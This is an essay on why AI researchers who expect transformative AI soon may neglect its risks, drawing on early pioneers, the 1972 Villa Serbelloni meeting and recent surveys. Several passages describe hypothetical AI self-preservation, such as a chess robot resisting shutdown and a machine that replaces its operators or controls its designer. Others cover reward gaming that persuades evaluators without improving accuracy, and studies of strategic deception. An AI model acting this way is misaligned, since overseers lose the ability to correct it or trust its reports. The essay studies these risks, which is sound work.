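# Why researchers who expect transformative AI soon may still neglect its risks

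## What is the puzzle, and what counts as neglecting a risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or proving theorems. Some people in the field expect machines to match or surpass most human abilities within years. The worry that such machines could do enormous harm is old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, traces it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Yet people who expect these machines soon do not always pay much attention to the harm. Some think the worry is mistaken, some have never looked into it, and others find it convincing but carry on as before.

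### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) admitted in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the definition leaves much to judgment, and added more concrete tests. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that went on to drive such a change. It would also qualify if it could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, at roughly what human workers cost. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons could qualify too, if they were powerful enough to drive the change. AI could meet the definition without being conscious or having the full range of human abilities.

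People can easily underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people took the phrase to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually refers to a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. Even electricity falls short of that standard, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), because it did not by itself change the nature of civilization in the same way. So someone who expects AI to be "as big as electricity" may not expect transformative AI, and their lack of worry about extinction would need less explanation.

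Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) requires AI to be better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, a standard few well-educated adults would meet. Forecasts also depend on the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the date with a 50% forecast probability was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

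"Short timelines" is the field's phrase for the belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years.

### Why powerful AI might be dangerous

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned with someone if it pursues the objectives that person intends. A misaligned system pursues something else. Developers can create one by accident, because they don't write a modern system's goals out by hand but train the system, and training can go wrong in more than one way.

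Developers sometimes reward a poor stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate. In other cases, the reward is sound but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

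A misplaced coin harms nobody, so the argument for danger needs a reason to think that a wrong goal in a very capable system would lead to something much worse. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system the same reasons to keep running and to gain resources, even if it has no fear, ambition or malice. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains it with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot cannot play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and to resist its owners changing its goal, because it would then play less chess.

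Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea and added the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't count on a machine to arrive at good values just because it is very intelligent. Even an agent with a modest goal may not behave modestly. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check the count again and again, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

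Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has built these ideas into an argument in six steps, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out before attacking it. In plain words, and with 2070 as Carlsmith's horizon:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to use.
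4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people, with large effects.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it ruins humanity's future for good.

Thorstad objects mainly to the way instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. Thorstad argues that even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other things, such as fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system could likewise have several goals that limit one another. Thorstad adds that language models already show a good grasp of morality. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure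 cancer faster, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons.

The bank example seriously weakens the quick version of the argument, in which usefulness leads straight to takeover. The GPT-4o example weakens it less, because it is evidence that the model knows what people want, and Bostrom's thesis allows for a system that knows this and pursues something else. A weaker form of convergence, which falls some way short of seizing control, also has some formal support. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and found that rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires.

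Experiments have not settled the matter either. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that would help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The main weakness was the artificial test settings. The systems studied also dated from mid-2025 or earlier and were well behind those of late 2026.

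Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. Power-seeking AI systems could cause such harm, and so could people who deliberately use powerful AI to cause it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts people passively ceding control to AI systems as loss of control.

### The puzzle

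Someone who thinks powerful AI is very far off has an easy reason not to work on its dangers. In a remark that Karnofsky quotes, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, and said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. The forecast is open to dispute, but Ng's choice of work is consistent with it.

Short timelines remove that reason. They also supply part of the case for danger, because anyone who holds them has more or less accepted the first two of Carlsmith's steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and a setting that lets them do so. The abilities it lists include making plans and carrying them out without help, despite obstacles. Much the same abilities would let AI do the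 work of scientists or take over most jobs. People who believe more strongly in the technology's power therefore seem to have more reason to attend to its dangers, but some of them give those dangers little attention.

A person can expect very powerful AI and also expect it to be safe, perhaps because more capable systems will understand instructions better. But that is a view about the risks, and reaching it carefully requires paying some attention to them.

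### Four cases that look alike

From outside, four quite different situations can produce the same lack of visible concern.

A researcher may not know the arguments. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 63% had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is weak evidence that they didn't know the idea, since about half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the same thing.

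Other researchers know the arguments and reject them. When Omohundro began lecturing on the subject, he expected listeners to see a problem and want to start on safe designs. Instead, some stood up, red in the face, and shouted that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others said that the logic applied only to creatures that had evolved. Thorstad also rejects the arguments, but more calmly. Someone who has considered the case and found it weak is acting consistently in leaving the problem alone, whether or not the judgment is correct.

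Some people accept the arguments but do nothing differently. A clear example would be an engineer who says in a survey that AI may well cause a catastrophe, but who for years doesn't change projects, raise the matter at work, or give any money or time to it. The pattern that Grace and colleagues found is less clear. Most respondents called one central alignment problem at least very important, but they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Someone can think a problem is important but that it is too early to make progress on it, though this position is hard to hold if they expect transformative AI soon.

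Last, people and organisations need separate judgments, because a person may act on a risk when their organisation does not. Suppose a tester at a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models) finds a dangerous behaviour and writes a warning, and the company releases the model on schedule anyway. The company may have neglected the risk even though the tester did not. The reverse also happens when a company runs a serious safety team but most of its staff leave the subject to that team. For an organisation, the relevant beliefs are those stated by its leaders and in its official documents.

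What would help depends on why a researcher neglects the risk. A good seminar might change the mind of someone who has never encountered the arguments, but it will do little for an engineer who already accepts them and has a launch date to meet.

### A test for neglect

Neglecting a risk here means giving it much less attention than one's own stated beliefs call for. Those beliefs cover how likely transformative AI is and how soon it might come, how likely a catastrophe is if it does, how much work done now would reduce that chance, and how much others are already doing. Attention includes a person's choice of projects, their use of time and money, and what they say to colleagues and in public.

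Under this test, whether someone neglects a risk depends on their own estimate of it, so applying the test doesn't require knowing the risk's true size. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% and ignores it is neglecting the risk, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Ignoring it would not count as neglect if they thought the chance was one in a million, even if that estimate was badly wrong.

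Comparing people's conduct with their own risk estimates is an imperfect test of neglect. Karnofsky suspected that people who answer surveys about AI mostly give off-the-cuff figures, and failing to act on such a figure is not a serious fault. People may also shade their estimates to suit their jobs, which makes the test too easy to pass, so it helps to ask how they arrived at the estimate. People who do not know the arguments have no estimate at all, so the test has to start from what they do believe. Someone who expects a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years has good reason to spend a few days finding out what might go wrong.

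### A worked illustration

Take a researcher who gives a 50% chance to transformative AI within ten years, and a 5% chance to catastrophe if it comes. The second figure is not an extreme one. It is the median that Grace and colleagues obtained when they asked AI researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to give the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The researcher's overall figure is

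0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025

or 2.5%, one chance in forty. This leaves out any risk from AI that arrives later than that. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, some eight billion people, the expected loss would be 200 million lives.

How much effort a risk deserves depends on both its size and how much of it the effort would remove, so a 2.5% risk does not imply that 2.5% of AI researchers should work on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 more people doing safety work (work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm) would remove a tenth of the risk. The overall chance would fall from 2.5% to 2.25%, which is worth 20 million lives in expectation, or 20,000 for each person. If they would remove only a thousandth of the risk, each person would still save 200 lives in expectation, which is more than most people could save in another career. These fractions are invented and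 nobody knows the real ones, but safety work compares well with most careers under either, even though the second is a hundred times smaller. Someone who disagrees has to argue that safety work achieves almost nothing, or else revise the 50% or the 5%.

If a field's members held these beliefs, they would keep moving people and money into safety work until one more person did about as much good there as in capability work (making AI systems able to do more). It is uncertain where that point lies, but a field with almost nobody working on safety would be far from it.

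The researcher might reply that transformative AI would also bring great benefits, perhaps including cures for diseases that kill millions. Those benefits are a reason to build it, but a much weaker reason to neglect its risks, since a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too. The researcher faces a trade-off only where making AI safer would delay it.

Not every researcher has to do safety work. The first person to work on a problem usually achieves more than the ten-thousandth, and skills differ. A chip designer may be of little use in alignment research and could do more by giving money or backing sensible rules. Researchers who accept the 2.5% figure still have smaller duties, which are to know the main arguments and to speak up when a project seems to make matters worse. These duties are greater for those who do capability work than for, say, a botanist with the same beliefs, because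 capability work may bring the risk closer. But even if everyone in a field met these duties, it could still have far too few people working on the danger, because each researcher could truthfully say that somebody else was better placed to do so.

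## Did the first AI researchers, who expected rapid success, attend to the dangers?

The founders of AI research are a natural first case for this test because they have a reputation for expecting quick success and ignoring what it might bring. Both parts of that reputation need correcting. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument about AI risk to a wide public, Nick Bostrom wrote that the pioneers for the most part never considered that their work might involve risk, and that they gave safety no lip service, let alone serious thought.

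### What the pioneers forecast

The field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and bold forecasts soon followed. Muehlhauser (2016) found the best-known ones and read them in context. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who had attended the workshop, said that the world already had machines that think, learn and create. He expected the range of problems they could handle to match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for this, but in the same talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another workshop participant, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

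Two forecasts that people quote even more often are shakier. One is Simon's statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, though Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the surrounding passage, Simon discussed how people and machines would divide the work, and he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face dealings with others. The second comes from a 1970 *Life* article in which Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and one of the researchers he had spent time with complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

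Of these forecasts, only the *Life* quotation put human-level AI within ten years. The others were for twenty years, a generation or a lifetime. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later claimed that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, said in April 1972 that it might take five years or five hundred. Few of the pioneers, then, clearly held short timelines in the present-day sense, but several expected success within their own careers, which was soon enough to make the dangers worth some thought.

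### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" People might keep control by cutting the power at the right moments, but they would still feel humbled as a species. He said that pigs or rats might also overtake humanity, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause for anxiety. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), in a timeline of early risk arguments, quotes another talk from about the same time, in which Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

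Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* presents Turing as a satirist of such fears who considered the prospect "remote". Turing certainly joked in places, but the quotation omits the rest of his sentence, where he denied that the danger was astronomically remote and called it a reason for anxiety. The article is more convincing about timing. In 1952 Turing said that a computer would need at least 100 years to pass his test for thinking, in which it must answer questions so well that people take it for a human. Someone who holds that view can consistently mention the danger on the radio and do nothing more about it.

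Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Some programs had already learned to play checkers from the record of earlier games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that they had partly escaped their maker's control. He also warned that machines act so fast that people may understand what one is doing only when it is too late to stop it.

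Wiener also saw that people may give a machine a goal that differs from what they want. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. A military machine that learned strategy from a badly scored war game might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Researchers have since demonstrated the same problem in AI systems trained with rewards for a poor stand-in for the intended goal.

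Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the leading checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put into it, except through an occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

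Samuel's own program was awkward evidence for this view. The British AI researcher Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, remarked that it had come to play far better than Samuel did, and credited it with helping to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Samuel's allowance for subsidiary intentions also concedes a good deal, since it covers the troublesome aim of Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off only because someone wanted it to play good chess. Samuel may have been wrong, but he did not neglect the argument. He had heard it and rejected it, and he does not seem to have changed his mind. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 article.

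I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, worried about the dangers and also gave definite, fairly early dates for success. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (about 13 to 30 years). He expected that once such a machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow and lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people. In a 1965 article he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

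Although Good was sounding an alarm, his article opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, as Gizmodo points out. Its most famous sentence calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition when they quote the sentence. Good was relying on the machine to explain how to make it safe.

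By 1970 Good wanted people to start addressing the dangers sooner. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he argued that even a small chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was worth considering because the consequences would be enormous (Good, 1970). He warned that cutting the power might not work, since the machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, but nothing seems to have come of the proposal.

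These warnings show that the idea of risk was available in respectable places throughout the period Bostrom describes. They are weaker evidence about the people who ran the AI laboratories, because Turing died two years before the Dartmouth workshop and Wiener was more a critic of the new machines than a builder of AI programs. Better evidence comes from what happened when the builders took up the subject themselves.

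### Villa Serbelloni, June 1972

From 11 to 15 June 1972, a working party met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, Italy, to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. Michie, who directed Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence, had spent almost two years arranging the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation, which owned the conference centre and supported the event. Historians hardly noticed the meeting until Powell (2023) reconstructed it from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Margaret Boden, who wrote the only earlier history to mention it, reported that McCarthy refused to come because it was "too early to speculate", but Powell found that he attended.

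The ten members were mostly insiders. Besides Michie and McCarthy, they included the academics Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox's research centre, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had also spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency. The only member with no background in the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie called his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, a bona fide member, but the organisers counted her among the wives. The villa's director thought that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

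Michie circulated Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine beforehand, along with a critical paper by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. On the first day and again on the last, he had everyone fill in a questionnaire about when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

Green's unpublished outline of the discussion lists the risks the group identified. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Automated networks might run cities with no regard for human values. Political megalomaniacs might use intelligent machines, and even democracies might turn tyrannical with better tools for watching, persuading and coercing their citizens. The outline also includes "international cut-throat competition in machine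 intelligence". This list makes it hard to agree with Bostrom that the pioneers did not pay even lip service to safety.

The outline also suggests state monitoring and control of access to large databases as safeguards against megalomaniacs. For loss of control, it proposes more research on programs that could understand other programs and systems that could understand other systems. Powell stresses that the members would not discuss whether any of these dangers gave them a reason to limit their own work.

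In their jointly signed closing statement, the members said that computing and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences". They recommended no action because they thought machine intelligence needed more time to reach a significant level of development. Balfour also doubted that the time was right for such an exercise.

Michie first planned to call the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and in April 1971 he described its subject entirely in terms of threats, such as lost jobs, damage to people's view of their own minds, and military dangers. The final title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The focus had shifted from what researchers ought to do to what might happen, and the agenda now included benefits as well as risks. Green's outline gives the two roughly equal space.

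Readers outside the group got an even milder version. In the journal *Nature* the following February, Michie described only one danger from the meeting, that city dwellers would come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control. He did not mention tyranny or competition between nations. He then listed benefits at greater length, including computer aids for artists and factories that could make one-off goods again. He did repeat the proposal for research on programs that could understand other programs, and suggested auditing procedures for software.

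### Why the group put off action

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was "too early" disingenuous and attributes it to two causes, one of which was money. The British government's research council had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to assess AI research in the country. His report, submitted in 1972, was especially critical of Michie's work and urged the council to move money away from building robots. Michie saw this coming, and wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". A scientist whose department may lose its grants has an obvious reason not to publish a list of the harms his research could do.

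The emphasis on benefits appeared while the threat was growing, which fits this explanation. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Powell says only that the report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. The explanation also fits some members better than others, since Lighthill had no power over the budgets of Xerox, IBM or Mitsubishi, although Powell notes that government money for basic research was getting scarcer in the United States too.

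Michie's later efforts are also evidence against giving too much weight to fear of losing funding, since he had the most to lose and yet persisted. He asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for it. He tried to hold a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of funds and participants. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh. Fear for his funding can account for the balanced agenda and perhaps for the cautious statement, but it does not explain why the other members mostly let the matter drop.

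The other cause Powell gives is faith that AI would solve its own problems, and McCarthy is the clearest example. He sent Michie the position he meant to take at the conference in April 1972. He thought computer programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, and that a machine equal to a human would far surpass people with the next generation of computers. But he thought policy could wait, because by the time researchers knew enough to build such a machine, they would know much more about the consequences of each policy and could also ask the machine. He doubted the conference would be useful and feared its members might waste one another's time.

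McCarthy considered the danger. He thought that machines would not develop a human-like desire for power unless someone deliberately programmed it in, but he saw an exception. If someone built a machine that improved itself in ways people did not understand, and programmed it to get its designer to press a reward button, the machine might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy judged that such efforts were too primitive in 1972 to be dangerous.

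This is close to a modern argument about misaligned AI, and McCarthy gave a reason for setting it aside. The weak point in his reasoning is his plan to ask an intelligent machine for policy advice, because people can rely on the advice only if they already have grounds to trust the machine, and finding those grounds is much of the problem. Good faced the same difficulty with his docile machine, and in 1982 he was still considering the option of building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of machine ethics. Many people today believe that AI will do the safety work.

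### Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists

The ten people at the villa may not have been typical of their field. Michie's article in *Nature* also reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered the question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than make it wither.

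According to a second report of the poll data, which Muehlhauser cites, 27% of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that these forecasts are not especially optimistic, and that almost three quarters of them had not yet proved wrong.

The takeover answers count against Bostrom's charge. Nearly half of those who replied called the risk substantial or worse, so the possibility can't have been unthinkable in the field. But the poll is only rough evidence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said very little about the method, and he did not report how many people skipped the question. Asking about takeover may also have introduced the idea to people who had never thought of it, and respondents could tick "substantial" quickly, without committing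 to anything.

Michie did not publish the number of respondents who both expected human-level machines soon and saw a substantial risk, which would be the most useful figure for judging neglect. The 27% who expected success within 20 years would be about 18 people if everyone answered, and anywhere from none to all of them might have feared a takeover.

### Weizenbaum's attack and the replies

Weizenbaum made the argument public in 1976 with *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He argued that computers should not do some tasks, above all those that call for human judgment, even if they can. He condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question their effect on humanity.

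Weizenbaum's colleagues responded with critical reviews. McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent. Michie, despite his own efforts, was hardly gentler. He wrote that any committed scientist who thought reason and technology "on balance, forces for good" would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy".

Powell shows that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group shared many worries, although historians have tended to describe a quarrel between a lone heretic and a complacent profession. Both were troubled by programs that nobody understands, by unintended side effects, and by what intelligent machines would do to people's image of themselves. They differed in their faith in the research. Weizenbaum had complained in 1972 about essays that expressed trust in computer scientists to protect the public from computers. The Serbelloni group had that paper among its readings, and went on to propose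 solving the problems of bad programs by writing better ones.

Taken literally, Weizenbaum's claim that researchers had failed to question their impact was wrong, since several of them had spent five days discussing it. His criticism of their conduct was stronger, because the discussion had changed almost nothing in what they built. But he mainly feared that people would surrender their judgment to machines, and the dispute did little to advance the question of whether machines might seize control.

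### Did they believe it, and could they have done anything?

The simplest defence of the pioneers is that they did not fully believe their own forecasts. Bold predictions attract money and attention, and the two most extreme ones were either milder in context or probably invented. The 42% in Michie's poll who expected to wait more than half a century had little reason to work on the dangers in 1972. McCarthy, however, was unsure only about the date. In a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that artificial intelligences would ultimately be able to do any intellectual task humans can, and faster. Someone who thinks the wait may be five years or five hundred can't plan only for the five hundred. Good made this point in 1970, saying that even a small chance of early success deserved attention.

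A second defence is that the machines were too weak to study. Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, the subject of the *Life* article, could barely move along a straight corridor, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Nobody could have tested such a machine for deception or attempts to resist shutdown, and most of what now counts as alignment research was not yet possible.

This is a good reason for the lack of experiments, but not for the lack of other work. Wiener used only a checkers program and a few fairy tales to explain how a machine could follow its orders and still ruin its owner. Good needed no machine to work out why an off switch might fail. The Serbelloni group itself named research that could begin at once, on auditing software and on programs that explain other programs. The kind of association Good proposed would have cost little, as would the second conference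 that Michie could not get his colleagues to attend.

Some researchers did keep the subject in mind. According to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), the field's international conference that year gave three sessions to the funding, applications and impact of AI. But Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early optimism had failed so visibly. Researchers who came to think the goal was very distant could stop considering the dangers without contradicting themselves.

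### "Too early" and the missing date

The leading figures mostly knew about the dangers but put off dealing with them. McCarthy, Michie and Green had all considered loss of control before the field's first slump, and Samuel had argued in print against the possibility. The pioneers gave safety a fair amount of lip service and some serious thought, but did very little work on it. Bostrom's claim that they gave it no lip service is nearly the reverse of the truth. It is harder to be sure about ordinary researchers, because almost the only evidence is a poll, and we don't know how many of them answered its question about takeover.

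Waiting can be sensible, because early work on a technology that does not exist may be wasted and later researchers will know more. But people who decide to wait need a way to tell when to stop. In the Serbelloni statement, the only signal was the development of machine intelligence to a "significant degree", which was left undefined, and nobody was given the job of watching for it. Good did set a date, 1980, but he had no organisation to hold anyone to it.

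McCarthy's version had a clearer condition, since researchers would settle on a policy once they understood intelligence well enough to build it. That assumed they would understand such machines before they could make them. He favoured writing programs based on a theory of intelligence, and warned that the alternative, a system that improves itself in ways people do not understand, might be dangerous without precautions. As Powell notes, the field later largely abandoned hand-written symbolic programs for neural networks, which learn from data. Developers can build highly capable neural networks without knowing in detail how they work, so the understanding McCarthy was waiting for did not come first.

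## How many of today's researchers expect transformative AI, worry about it and work on its risks?

Surveys of AI researchers have grown since Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, and two recent ones each drew thousands of responses. Most surveys show how soon researchers expect very capable machines and how much they worry, but rarely whether the people who expect the machines soon are the ones who worry. Michie's poll had the same main gap.

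### When do researchers expect AGI?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most recent figures. Every month the institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

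Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 if it happened. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.25 gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, thirteen years away. So the typical expert on the panel does not expect AGI soon, though a 20% chance is not remote.

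The panel also forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, 24% to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11% to something comparable with the rise of humans. Electricity falls short of the standard for transformative AI, but the top two levels seem to meet it, and experts gave them a combined 35%. That is well above the 20% for AGI. Part of the gap may arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% is a median, and a few very confident people can pull an average up. AI could also transform the world without meeting the institute's demanding definition of AGI.

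These forecasts may already be out of date. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, which measures this, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

An older and larger survey, conducted by Grace and colleagues for AI Impacts in October 2023, received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, of high-level machine intelligence, able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, cautions that surveys like this may attract researchers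 who are optimistic about their field's potential, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

### How worried are they?

The results of the two largest surveys seem to conflict on this. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Estimates varied widely, with 58% of respondents giving such an outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% giving it at least 10%.

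*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found much less alarm. The team, at University College London (UCL), wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on a preprint site since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. When asked to say in their own words "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

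The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is happening now. The most common worry in the UCL answers, malicious use, came up in only 11% of them. The team counted some worries related to existential risk separately, including "alignment and control" (4%) and human disempowerment (1%), and filed the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under a general "safety" heading. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together come to at most about 8%, close to the figure for misinformation. But merging categories also raises the figures for other worries, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

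The UCL team also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

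In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one.

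### How wording moves the answers

Small changes to a question can move researchers' forecasts by decades. In the AI Impacts survey, forecasts differed greatly depending on whether the question asked about "occupations" or "tasks", and on how respondents had to express their forecasts. Half of them said how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The rest gave the chance that it would be possible within 10, 20 or 40 years. The first group's forecasts reached 50% at 17 years, and the second group's at 34 years.

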